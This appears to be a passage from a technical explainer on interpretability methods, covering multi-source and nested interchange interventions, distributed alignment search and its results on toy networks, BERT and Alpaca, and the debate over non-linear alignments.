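This separates the choice of variables from the choice of inputs. A separate equation has to hold for each choice of variables, and an experimenter can estimate how often it holds by sampling sets of $n+1$ inputs. An experimenter can also vary one input while keeping the others fixed. In hierarchical equality, for instance, the high-level answer depends only on $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, so when both come from sources, changing the base should not change the output. If it does, some activations outside the two parts must be carrying information from the base to the output.

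Lorenz and Tull call the relation interchange abstraction when the equation holds for every choice of variables. They prove that it is constructive abstraction restricted to inserted values that come from the network's own runs, so it is weaker than a version that covers every value a part could hold. Geiger and colleagues already build this restriction into their alignments, which don't translate activations that no input produces. But the restriction applies to each part separately, so the values inserted into different parts need not occur together on any input.

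### The handcrafted equality network

The network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for hierarchical equality is small enough to work through in full. Let $p$ be the distance between the encodings of the first two shapes and $q$ the distance between those of the last two. Each shape has two coordinates, so four hidden neurons can represent each distance. For each coordinate, one neuron computes the first shape's value minus the second's and another computes the reverse, and both replace negative results with zero. The four values add up to the distance, and all four are zero if the shapes are the same.

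The part for $Y_1$ gives $p$ in this way, and the part for $Y_2$ gives $q$. The later layers compute the score

$$|p-q| - (1-\varepsilon)(p+q),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

Suppose first that all unequal shapes are the same distance $d$ apart. If both pairs are equal, $p$ and $q$ are 0 and so is the score. If both are unequal, the first term is 0 and the score is $-2(1-\varepsilon)d$, which is negative. If exactly one pair is equal, the score is $d - (1-\varepsilon)d = \varepsilon d$, which is positive. The score is therefore positive exactly when the correct answer is False.

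This conflicts with the labels in the paper. The paper assigns the score to the output neuron for True, sets the neuron for False to 0, and has the network output True when the True neuron is larger. With these labels, the network would give the wrong answer on every input. Exchanging the two labels would not fully fix this, because two equal pairs produce a tie at 0, which the paper's rule treats as False. The example works if a positive score means False and any other score means True, and the calculations below use that reading. Readers reproducing the example can check the sign convention in the companion notebook, which contains the code for verifying the network.

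Now let unequal shapes be a distance of 2 apart and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1. The base is (circle, circle, triangle, triangle), $s_1$ is (triangle, triangle, square, square) and $s_2$ is (triangle, square, triangle, circle). The intervention takes $Y_1$ from $s_1$ and $Y_2$ from $s_2$.

| Run | $p$ | $q$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 0 | True |
| $s_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | True |
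| $s_2$ | 2 | 2 | −3.6 | True |
| Base with $Y_1$ from $s_1$ and $Y_2$ from $s_2$ | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | False |

The intervened score is 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2, so the network outputs False. In the high-level model, $Y_1$ is True on $s_1$ and $Y_2$ is False on $s_2$, so the predicted output is also False. All three ordinary runs output True, so the False output cannot be a copy of the output from any of them.

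The insertion for $Y_1$ makes no difference here because the first pair is equal on both the base and $s_1$, so its four neurons are zero either way. Both variables change if we keep the base but take $Y_1$ from (triangle, square, circle, circle) and $Y_2$ from (circle, circle, square, triangle). Without insertions, the answer for both sources is False. With both insertions, $p$ and $q$ are 2, the score is −3.6 and the answer is True, as predicted.

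For this task, that prediction has to match the base's ordinary answer, because the second change reverses the effect of the first. A network that ignored both insertions would therefore pass, so the experimenter should also run the two single swaps. Inserting only $Y_1$ or only $Y_2$ gives a score of 0.2 and the answer False, whereas a network that ignored the insertion would still answer True.

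Geiger and colleagues report that the network agrees with the algorithm on every intervention, including over half a million choices of a base and two sources. The two parts together make up the whole first hidden layer, and the later layers receive nothing else. So taking $Y_1$ from $s_1$ and $Y_2$ from $s_2$ puts this layer into the same state as an ordinary input made of the first pair of $s_1$ followed by the second pair of $s_2$. In the first example, that input is (triangle, triangle, triangle, circle). If the network is right on all 81 ordinary inputs, it must also be right on all of these interventions.

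The network is right on all 81 inputs only if $\varepsilon$ is chosen suitably, because the paper gives the shapes random encodings and the distances between them will differ. When both pairs are unequal and $p$ is larger than $q$, the score stays at or below zero as long as $q$ is at least $\varepsilon p/(2-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the smaller distance has to be at least about 5% of the larger. Otherwise the network treats the closer pair as though its shapes were equal.

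The handcrafted network cannot show what a second source adds, because its two parts fill the layer. Setting both from different sources therefore has the same effect on the answer as running the network on $s_2$ and swapping in only $Y_1$ from $s_1$. The 2023 version of the paper used a trained network in which this equivalence does not hold. In its second hidden layer, two neurons were assigned to $Y_1$, two others to $Y_2$, and the remaining four to neither variable. Those four kept their values from the base, so a two-source intervention could mix activations from three inputs. Geiger and colleagues trained this network on interchange interventions, using the high-level model's predictions as the correct answers, and report that it too agreed with the algorithm on every intervention.

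The handcrafted network shows how interchange abstraction differs from the stronger condition. Suppose an experimenter sets the four neurons for $Y_1$ directly, so that $p$ is 0.05, a distance that no two shapes have. If $q$ is 0, the score is 0.05 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.005 and the answer is False, which matches the algorithm only if the first pair counts as unequal. If $q$ is 2, the score is 1.95 − 0.9 × 2.05 = 0.105 and the answer is also False, which matches only if the first pair counts as equal. No value of $Y_1$ fits both cases, so the algorithm describes the network when the inserted activations come from real inputs, but not for every setting of the neurons.

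### The objection from mixed states

Interventions with several sources can easily create a mixed state, which is a combination of activations from different runs that no single input produces. Each inserted part comes from a real run, but the parts may never occur together, or never alongside the activations left from the base run.

A critic could object that failures in such states prove little. Training adjusts a network's behaviour only in the states that its training inputs produce, and what it does in other states may be an accident of the weights. For example, a later layer might rescale its input by the overall size of the activations, as layers in many networks do, and the parts for $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ might be similar in size to each other on every real input. If an experimenter combines a large part from one source with a small part from another, the rescaling could shrink the small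 part so much that the next layer processes it incorrectly. The network would then give the wrong answer, even though on every real input the two parts hold the right variables and the network combines them correctly.

This objection also applies to single-variable swaps. In the small conjunction network that Geiger and colleagues used in 2022, the failing swap combines $h_1 = 0.45$ from (True, False) with $h_2 = 0.5$ from (False, True). As they note, no input produces this state. The four inputs give the pairs (0, 0), (0.45, 0.05), (0.05, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.55). (If the network accepted fractions, an input of about (0.90, 0.91) would produce the state, so whether a state counts as mixed depends on which inputs one allows.) Anyone who trusts single swaps has therefore already accepted some mixed states. More sources can take the network further from its ordinary states, but they do not introduce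 a new kind of problem.

The main reply to the objection is that the hypothesis itself covers mixed states. It claims that the network implements the equality algorithm, which means the answer depends on the two parts only through the values of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. Any activations that stand for $Y_1 =$ True should then work with any activations that stand for $Y_2 =$ False, whichever inputs they come from. Geiger and colleagues describe their tests similarly, as checking that every value a part takes on some input can be used in every context that actually occurs. If the network fails on some of these combinations, the claim as stated is false.

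In the conjunction network, an intervention that produces a strange state can also expose an error in the hypothesis. When the network runs on (True, True) with $h_1$ taken from (True, False), the first input is True in both cases, so no high-level value changes and the predicted output is still True. But $h_1$ drops from 0.5 to 0.45 while $h_2$ stays at 0.55. The sum is now exactly 1, and the network outputs False because it needs a sum greater than 1 to output True. The hypothesis treats 0.45 and 0.5 as the same value, but the difference changes the network's output. Two of the network's six failing swaps fail this way, one because $h_1$ carries a trace of the second input and the other because $h_2$ carries a trace of the first. The claimed match does not account for either trace, since it assumes that each hidden unit represents only one input.

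### How far the reply holds

The reply succeeds against the claim of an exact abstraction. Researchers often want something weaker, such as an algorithm that describes how the network handles the inputs it receives in practice, and a failure in a mixed state does not rule this out. But they can't limit the weaker claim to runs without interventions, because every algorithm that gives the right answers would then pass. They have to say which interventions the claim covers, preferably before they see the results.

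Interchange intervention accuracy counts every failure equally, whether the network misses by a little or a lot. In the conjunction network, the failing sums are 0.95 and 1, just short of what is needed, and a single training step repaired all six swaps without changing any ordinary answer. This looks more like a slightly imperfect version of the proposed algorithm than a different algorithm. A network that stored the final answer in the part for $Y_1$ would miss by far more. Reporting the network's raw scores alongside its answers would distinguish the two cases.

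The reply is weakest when the high-level values themselves can never occur together. Suppose a network sorts numbers into small (up to 3), medium (above 3 and up to 5) and large (above 5), and a high-level model has the variables

$$Y_1 = [x > 5], \qquad Y_2 = [x > 3].$$

No number makes $Y_1$ True and $Y_2$ False, but two sources can supply that combination. An algorithm that counts the True variables would then output "medium", because one is True, while an algorithm that checks $Y_1$ first would output "large". Both algorithms classify every number correctly, but a researcher who wants to know which one the network runs can use an intervention with this impossible combination to tell them apart. If she claims only that the network computes these two comparisons and uses them to sort numbers, the predicted output for this combination depends on an arbitrary choice in how she wrote the high-level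 model, so a failure there should not count against her claim.

Hierarchical equality does not have this problem, because all four combinations of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ occur on real inputs. For other tasks, an experimenter can list the combinations that occur and report accuracy on them separately from the rest.

Three controls help show why a network fails in a mixed state. The first uses sources on which every variable has the same value as on the base. The predicted output is then the network's ordinary answer on the base (assuming the network and the high-level model agree there), so any failure comes from swapping activations that should be interchangeable. The failure rate measures how much the mixing itself disturbs the network. If interventions that do change the variables fail about as often, their failures provide little evidence about whether the network uses the new values wrongly.

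Another control is an ordinary run on a matching input, one that gives the high-level variables the values the experimenter inserted. For hierarchical equality, the matching input joins the first pair of one source to the second pair of the other. If the network also gets the matching input wrong, it has a problem with this combination of values even without an intervention. If it gets the matching input right but fails under the intervention, the failure depends on something other than the values of the high-level variables. This happens in the conjunction network, which answers True on (True, True) but False when $h_1$ and $h_2$ come from (True, False) and (False, True).

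To find where the extra information is, the experimenter can keep the sources fixed and change the base. If the high-level variables she set fully determine the answer, the predicted output stays the same, so any change in the network's output must come from activations outside the parts. This would reveal the side route in the first of the three toy networks above. In the conjunction network, changing the base makes no difference when both hidden units come from sources, because nothing else reaches the output. Of the 64 choices of a base and two sources, 52 succeed, the same 81.25% as for single swaps. The extra information must therefore be inside $h_1$ and $h_2$.

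The same objection does not apply to success in a mixed state. A network trained only on ordinary inputs was not directly trained to handle these combinations, so if it gives the predicted answer for many of them, it is unlikely to have memorized the right responses. But a network trained on interchange interventions, like the one in the 2023 paper, was rewarded for exactly these responses, so the experimenter needs to test it with sources that training did not use. Geiger and colleagues raise the general problem that an abstraction may hold when the base and sources come from the training data but fail when they come from the test data.

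## Several variables inside one activation vector

So far, each high-level variable has had its own neurons, as in the hand-built equality network. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect this separation. One neuron may respond partly to $Y_1$ and partly to $Y_2$, and overwriting it then changes both variables. The multi-source intervention that Geiger and colleagues defined requires targets that don't overlap, so the targets can't be neurons that both variables share. Two variables that share every neuron can still occupy different directions in the activation vector, and an experimenter can set each direction from its own source.

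### Two neurons that each carry both variables

The 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues on distributed representations illustrates this with another network for logical conjunction. The high-level model is the same as before, with $V_1$ and $V_2$ copying the two inputs. With 1 for True and 0 for False, the network has two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

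and it outputs True when $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8. The weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries some of both inputs.

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1+h_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (False, False) | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| (True, False) | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | False |
| (False, True) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| (True, True) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Suppose an experimenter aligns $V_1$ with $h_1$ and $V_2$ with $h_2$. On the base (False, False), she takes $V_1$ from (True, True) and $V_2$ from (False, True). Both inserted values are True, so the predicted output is True. But the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and outputs False. This pair of sources fails on every base, which makes 4 failures among the 64 two-source interventions.

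Now rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = h_1\cos 20^\circ + h_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad y_2 = -h_1\sin 20^\circ + h_2\cos 20^\circ.$$

On every input, $y_1$ equals $x_1$ and $y_2$ equals $x_2$. The two variables share both neurons, but each has its own direction. When the experimenter repeats the intervention in these coordinates, (True, True) supplies $y_1 = 1$ and (False, True) supplies $y_2 = 1$. Rotating (1, 1) forward gives the hidden vector (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, and the network outputs True as predicted.

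The neuron-by-neuron alignment can also give the right answer by coincidence. Taking $V_1$ from (True, False) and $V_2$ from (False, True) produces the hidden vector (0.94, 0.94), whose sum is again 1.88, so the output is True. But in the rotated coordinates this vector is about (1.20, 0.56), which is not a pair of truth values. The output is correct only because the excess in one coordinate cancels the shortfall in the other.

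A perfect score also doesn't establish that 20 degrees is the right angle. A short calculation shows that every rotation between about 14 and 23 degrees passes all 64 interventions, because small errors in the inserted values don't push the sum across the threshold. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can therefore show that an alignment works on the tested inputs without determining exactly where the variables are.

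### The distributed interchange intervention

Geiger and colleagues call the general operation a distributed interchange intervention. It acts on one activation vector, such as a layer's output. After the rotation, each high-level variable $Y_j$ has its own group of coordinates.

1. Run the network on the base input $b$ and on each source input $s_j$, and store the activation vector from every run.
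2. Multiply each stored vector by the rotation $R$.
3. Build a new vector. For each variable being set, copy its coordinates from the rotated vector of its own source. Copy all other coordinates from the rotated vector of the base.
4. Multiply the new vector by $R^{-1}$ to return to ordinary neuron activations.
5. Put the result into the base run, let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the output with the predicted output.

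Write $h(x)$ for the activation vector on input $x$. Let $P_j$ be the operation that keeps the coordinates of $Y_j$ and sets the rest to zero, and let $P_0$ do the same for the coordinates that stay with the base. The new vector is

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\Big(P_0R\,h(b)+\sum_{j=1}^{k}P_jR\,h(s_j)\Big).$$

Since the projections together cover every coordinate exactly once, this is the same as

$$h^{*} = h(b)+\sum_{j=1}^{k}R^{-1}P_jR\,\big(h(s_j)-h(b)\big).$$

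In this form, each source contributes only the part of its difference from the base that lies in its variable's directions. If $R$ leaves every vector unchanged, the coordinates are the neurons themselves and the operation reduces to the ordinary multi-source intervention. The ordinary intervention's requirement that targets not overlap becomes a requirement that the groups of directions be perpendicular to one another.

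### Learning the rotation

The right rotation for the two-neuron network can be worked out from its weights, but in a trained network nobody knows it in advance. Geiger and colleagues therefore find it by gradient descent, a method they call distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS changes only the rotation and keeps the network's weights and the high-level model fixed.

Each training example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, a list of the variables to set, and the predicted output $z^{*}$ from the high-level model. Let $p_R(z^{*})$ be the probability that the network assigns to the predicted output after the distributed intervention with rotation $R$. The loss is the cross-entropy

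$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,\,s_1,\dots,s_k)}\log p_R\big(z^{*}\mid b,s_1,\dots,s_k\big).$$

The experimenter trains the rotation with a loss based on the probabilities because they change smoothly as the rotation changes. IIA would not work as a loss because it changes in jumps and so provides no gradient. After training, the experimenter uses IIA to score the rotation.

DAS optimizes a rotation only for its effect on the output and never uses labels for the intermediate variables. A probe, by comparison, is a classifier that learns to predict the value of $Y_1$ from the activations, and it can succeed even if the later layers don't use that information. With DAS, the experimenter still has to choose the layer and the number of directions for each variable, and gradient descent can settle on a poor rotation. Geiger and colleagues therefore ran the search three times from different starting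 points and reported the best result.

For high-level models with two variables, they randomly chose whether each example set both variables from two sources or one variable from one source. They report a single score for the mixture and do not give the proportions. A score of 1.00 means that every example of both kinds passed, but a lower score is harder to interpret. If half the examples used two sources, a score of 0.97 could mean 97% on both kinds, or 100% on single-source examples and 94% on two-source examples. With the same even split, the toy network with the side route would score 87.5%, because it passed every single-source intervention and three quarters of the two-source ones.

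### Two equalities in a trained network

The first experiment used the hierarchical equality task. Each input contained four objects, each a random vector of four numbers, for 16 numbers in total. The network had three hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons and classified every test input correctly, including inputs with objects that weren't in the training data. Geiger and colleagues then fitted rotations for several high-level models, using 640,000 intervention examples for each.

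The model with both equalities did best in layer 1. The table compares its IIA there with that of a model whose only intermediate variable is the equality of the first pair. The third column gives the number of directions that keep their base values when both variables are set.

| Neurons in the layer | Directions per variable | Directions left to the base | IIA, both equalities | IIA, first equality only |
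|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 14 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 2 | 12 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 2 | 28 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 4 | 24 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 16 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The perfect score comes from using eight directions per variable in a layer of 16 neurons, so the two variables fill the layer and nothing from the base remains, as in the handcrafted network. The two-source examples therefore test new pairs of inputs but never mix information from the base and both sources. The rows with a score of 0.97 are better evidence than the perfect score that the two equalities determine the answer, because most of the layer still carries information from the base in those rows, yet the output nearly always follows the sources.

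The table also suggests that the search sometimes fails. The perfect alignment for both equalities includes eight directions that hold the first equality, so swapping only those directions must work nearly every time. But the separate search for the first equality, also with eight directions, reached only 0.90. If both searches used the same trained network, gradient descent missed a better rotation. A low DAS score is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent.

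Geiger and colleagues tested whether the rotation was necessary by comparing it with two methods that use whole neurons. The first converted the learned rotation into the closest assignment of whole neurons, by repeatedly matching the neuron and direction with the largest weight between them. IIA in layer 1 fell to 0.73. The second searched directly for groups of neurons and reached 0.60. This is called a brute-force search, but it tried only blocks of neighbouring neurons, so it missed the better assignment that scored 0.73. That score is still far below the 1.00 reached with the rotation.

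The match disappeared in the later layers. The two-variable model scored between 0.51 and 0.67 in layer 2 and around 0.50, or chance, in layer 3. A natural interpretation is that layer 1 computes the equalities and the later layers combine them into the answer.

The scores come from the same examples used to train the rotation, but overfitting is unlikely in the smaller network. A rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 free parameters, far too few to memorize hundreds of thousands of examples.

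Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the directions for the first equality store the equality or just the objects. They kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one inside those directions to find a part that encodes the first object's identity. The best IIA was 0.51. By this test, the network represents the equality without a separable representation of the objects being compared.

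### Entailment and negation in BERT

In the second experiment, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses this pattern, since people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments.

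The high-level model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. The answer is the relation between the words, or its opposite if there is a negation. As in hierarchical equality, changing either variable alone flips the answer, and changing both restores it.

The rotation acted on a single vector of 768 numbers, at the special token from which BERT makes its final classification. These are the results for three layers:

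| Directions per variable | Both variables: layer 7 | Both variables: layer 9 | Both variables: layer 11 | Entailment only: layer 7 | Entailment only: layer 9 | Entailment only: layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect score in layer 9 is in one respect stronger than the one for hierarchical equality, because the two-source examples here mix three inputs and the network still gives the predicted answer. The two variables take up 512 of the 768 directions, so the other 256 keep their base values. The vectors at every other token also keep their base values, and later attention layers can still read them. The assignment of whole neurons closest to the learned rotation scored 0.51, no better than chance.

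It is weaker in another respect, because the rotation could overfit. A rotation of 768 coordinates has almost 295,000 free parameters, and Geiger and colleagues trained it on 24,000 examples. Accuracy on unseen examples, which the paper plots in an appendix, therefore matters more than it did for the small network.

The layer 7 results are the most relevant to joint tests. Entailment alone scored 0.88 to 0.91, but the model with both variables scored only 0.65 to 0.67. The two-variable model adds negation as well as joint interventions, so the drop doesn't establish that a joint test exposed a failure that single-variable tests missed. Perhaps layer 7 does not yet hold negation at the token examined. Suppose the examples were split equally among swaps of entailment, negation and both. With 0.90 on the entailment swaps and chance on the rest, the score would be about 0.63, close to the observed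 value, even with no interaction between the variables.

The search may also have missed a good rotation, as it apparently did in the equality network. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would score the same layer-7 alignment separately on entailment swaps, negation swaps and two-source interventions. If the alignment did well on both kinds of single swap but poorly on the two-source interventions, that would show a failure that only joint tests detect.

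Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the entailment directions and separated the identities of the two words with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the apparent entailment variable was a data structure containing two words. A swap transfers both words together, and the later layers can compute the relation from them, so the output changes as if the relation itself had been swapped.

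A further test could take one word from one source and the other word from a second source. But entailment is ambiguous for many such pairs, and Geiger and colleagues give "car" and "tree" as an example. When they swapped single words, they avoided this problem by choosing replacements that were either more general or more specific than the word they would be paired with. Multi-source tests on natural language will often need similar filtering, because the high-level model must predict an output for every combination the sources can produce.

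### Price brackets in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many directions each variable needs. They prompted the model to output "yes" only if a given price lay between two bounds, and its answers were correct 85% of the time.

One high-level model has two variables,

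$$Y_1 = [\text{price} > \text{lower bound}], \qquad Y_2 = [\text{price} < \text{upper bound}],$$

and answers yes when both are True. Its best IIA was 0.86, slightly above the model's ordinary accuracy. A high-level model with only $Y_1$ reached 0.90. Two alternatives did worse: one that first computes the midpoint of the bracket reached 0.70, and one that passes the whole bracket to the last step reached 0.72. Chance for these two is about 0.60 and not 0.50, so the results give them little support.

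The paper's definitions allow several sources, but each example in the experiment had a base, a single source and an indicator of which variable to swap. The score of 0.86 therefore shows that each boundary check responds to swaps roughly as predicted. The experiment did not test what happens when the lower-bound check comes from one prompt, the upper-bound check from another and everything else from a third.

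Some single-source swaps in this task still produce an impossible combination of values, like the one in the example of sorting numbers by size. If the base price is too high and the source price is too low, swapping $Y_1$ makes both variables False. The high-level model outputs no for this combination, but a rule that outputs yes whenever the two variables are equal outputs yes. Both rules answer every real prompt correctly. An average over all swaps can hide these cases, so experimenters should report them separately.

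Wu and colleagues tested the alignments on new prompts. A rotation for $Y_1$ fitted with the bracket from $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.95 with the bracket from $2.51 to $5.51. The two-variable alignment kept an IIA of 0.83 when irrelevant sentences came before the instruction, and also when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The rotation had about 16.8 million entries and was fitted on 20,000 examples, so this transfer is better evidence than the score on the original task. Each successful variable took up only 5% to 10% of the activation vector.

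### Can a flexible alignment fit anything?

DAS selects the rotation that gives the best match between the network and the high-level model. A critic can object that a flexible enough search will find a good match in any network, even one that doesn't run the algorithm, so the score would measure the power of the search.

Geiger and colleagues checked this by applying DAS to random, untrained networks that answered hierarchical equality at chance. In small networks, DAS could not raise IIA. IIA began to rise as they made the hidden layer far larger than the 16-number input. They took this as confirmation that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure, but can exploit random structure when there is enough of it. The control supports the results for networks of 16 and 32 neurons, but it is a reason for caution with large models, because a wide layer gives the rotation many more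 parameters. A rotation of 1,600 coordinates has nearly 1.3 million parameters, twice the number of examples in the main equality experiment.

Wu and colleagues found the same problem at full scale. They ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a randomly initialized model with Alpaca's architecture, which got almost none of the price questions right. The alignments scored up to 69%, about the score from always giving the most frequent answer. They also found directions that made the random model favour the words "dog" and "give". But the random model's alignments fell to 0% on every robustness test that the real alignments had passed, and when they moved them to a model with a different random seed.

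Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) make a more fundamental version of the objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A rotation is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require alignments to be. They allow any reversible function of a layer's activations in place of $R$ and prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task.

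The assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed (as all texts can), that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, that for every possible answer, each layer has some setting of its activations that leads to it, and that the network has room for every variable, with a coordinate to spare in each layer. The authors argue that these hold at least approximately in practice. For example, they found no two inputs with the same hidden state among 1.28 million random inputs to their small equality network.

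### Why extra sources do not escape the theorem

Multi-source tests don't rule out such alignments, even though they check many more combinations. The theorem covers interventions on any set of variables, with each value taken from its own run, even if that run was itself intervened on.

An example with two variables and four possible inputs shows why. Suppose the flexible map gives every activation vector three new coordinates: one for $Y_1$, one for $Y_2$ and one left over. Suppose also that each coordinate takes a different value for each input. A two-source intervention takes one coordinate from $s_1$, one from $s_2$ and one from $b$, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible triples. In four of these, all three coordinates come from the same input, and the map has to send each triple back to the activation vector that its input produces. The other 60 never occur in an ordinary run, so the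 map may send them anywhere.

For each of the 60 triples, the high-level model predicts an answer. The map's designer picks an unused activation vector from which the later layers produce that answer, and defines it as the representation of the triple. An unused vector is always available because a small change to a vector that gives a confident answer leaves the answer the same, so infinitely many vectors produce each answer. The network then passes every two-source test without combining $Y_1$ with $Y_2$, because the designer chose each vector to produce the predicted answer.

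Using more sources adds triples to the list, and intervening inside source runs adds still more, but the map can accommodate all of them as long as the combinations can be listed. Sutter and colleagues handle the general case by building the map one layer at a time and making sure that the leftover coordinates preserve the information later layers need.

A rotation lacks this freedom because its parameters, once fixed, determine every mixed vector through the formula above. Each new combination of sources therefore adds a constraint on the same parameters. In the 16-neuron equality network, only 120 parameters have to satisfy all of these constraints. Multi-source tests are valuable when the class of alignments is narrow, and lose their value as it widens. The experimenter has to justify the restriction to linear maps on other grounds.

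Those grounds are disputed. Geiger and colleagues noted in 2023 that a non-linear map might suit some variables better, but they expected such maps to be hard to find and, given the linear connections inside networks, rarely necessary. Sutter and colleagues cite several findings against this, including work by Csordás and colleagues in 2024 on recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. They also mention language models that represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. These two cases may be less of a problem than they sound, because a circle fits inside two directions and DAS can swap both together.

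### What flexible maps did in practice

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues also tested whether it could be learned. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and repeated the hierarchical equality experiment, drawing a separate source for each variable they set.

With rotations, IIA for the two equalities again dropped sharply by the third layer, but with the more powerful maps it was close to perfect in every layer. The finding that the equalities are in layer 1 therefore depends on the kind of alignment allowed. Since the activations still differ for every input, a flexible map can recover the equalities from layer 3, even if the network no longer uses them there.

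The most flexible map also exceeded 80% IIA on held-out examples in random, untrained networks, so multi-source tests did not prevent a high score in practice either. This result is limited because each variable had eight of the layer's 16 coordinates, so the two-source interventions again replaced the whole layer and never mixed three inputs. It would be useful to test whether the score stays high when most of the layer keeps its base values.

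They obtained an even starker result on a task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small, choosing the right name at the end of a sentence. The high-level model had one intermediate variable, for the order in which the names appear. A non-linear map reached 100% IIA on randomly initialized Pythia language models. With only one variable, the experiment did not test multi-source interventions, but it shows that a perfect IIA cannot be treated as sufficient evidence without considering the map.

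Other results from the same paper favour the method's defenders. When the training and test sentences used different names, the flexible map for the naming task failed on the test sentences. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalization should be central to this kind of analysis. They also tried to align the equality network with an algorithm that only copies the first object and does everything else in the last step. Although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists, IIA stayed near 50%. The map could memorize 1,000 training examples and score over 99% on them, but when trained on 1.28 million it did not get above 55%, even on the training examples.

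Multi-source interventions could provide a stronger test if an experimenter fit the alignment using only single-variable swaps, then tested it on two-source interventions with new inputs. A map that had only memorized the right result for each single swap would have no stored result for a combination of three inputs (a base and two sources), while an alignment that had located two real variables should still work. Training on both kinds of example, as in the 2023 experiments, rules out this test. The test would not be conclusive, since flexible maps sometimes generalize for reasons that Sutter and colleagues say they do not yet understand. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would show how much of the score to discount.

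Sutter and colleagues themselves lean towards linear maps for the naming task. During training, IIA with a linear map rose roughly as the largest model learned the task, whereas the strongest non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start. They admit that their preference is an intuition they can't turn into a formal argument. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned some of the task itself.

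### A linear alignment that misleads

Restricting the search to rotations doesn't remove every false match. Sutter and colleagues describe a criticism by Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that swapping the value along a direction can change the output by activating a parallel pathway that does not normally carry the variable. A toy network with three neurons illustrates how this can happen.

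Let the input $v$ be either 1 or −1, and let the correct answer be $v$ itself. The neurons are

$$a = v, \qquad c = 0, \qquad d = v,$$

and the output is the sign of $d + 2c$. Nothing reads $a$, and $c$ is always zero in ordinary runs, so the network gets its answer from $d$. Now take the direction halfway between $a$ and $c$, and swap only that direction from a source $s$ into a base $b$. The neurons become

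$$a = \frac{b+s}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{s-b}{2}, \qquad d = b,$$

and $d + 2c$ is $b + (s-b) = s$. The network outputs the source's answer every time. The swapped direction has a perfect IIA, although it picks up the variable from a neuron that nothing reads and affects the output through a neuron that never varies.

Adding a second source reveals the problem, while changing the base does not, because $c$ always makes up exactly the difference. Suppose the experimenter also sets $d$ from another input $t$. If the swapped direction held the variable that determines the answer, the output would still be $s$. Instead, the network computes the sign of $t + s - b$. When $b = s = 1$ and $t = -1$, the output is −1 rather than 1, so the claim fails.

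The joint test does not identify $d$ as the right location, though. When $s$ and $b$ differ, the output follows $s$ whatever the value of $d$, so the claim that $d$ alone determines the answer also fails. To settle the matter, the experimenter must notice that $c$ is zero on every real input. Researchers disagree about whether the halfway direction is a false match. Sutter and colleagues report a 2024 reply in which Wu and colleagues argued that such illusions may be artefacts of particular evaluation methods and that they depend on the definition of causality used.

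## Nested interventions: intervening on the source run

So far, the inserted activations have come from unmodified runs of the network on source inputs. In a recursive or nested intervention, the experimenter first changes something in the source run, lets the network recompute whatever depends on that change, and then stores the activations to insert.

### The recursive definition

Geiger and colleagues define these interventions one layer at a time. Depth 0 is an ordinary interchange intervention, with one source or several. For depth $m+1$, take source inputs $s_1,\dots,s_k$, targets $T_1,\dots,T_k$ that don't overlap, and interventions $i_1,\dots,i_k$ of depth $m$, one for each source. The new intervention is

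$$\bigcup_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{Proj}_{T_j}\big(\mathrm{Solve}(N_{s_j\circ i_j})\big),$$

where $N_{s_j\circ i_j}$ is the network running on $s_j$ with the intervention $i_j$ in place. The only difference from the multi-source formula is the $i_j$. (The published definition draws its targets from a set $\mathbf{V}^*$, which belongs to the distributed interventions that the paper defines next. For targets among the network's own activations, the formula works as written here.)

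At any depth of nesting, the result is still a list of activations and the values to give them, and the experimenter can apply it to any base input. The list does not include the number of nesting levels used to produce it.

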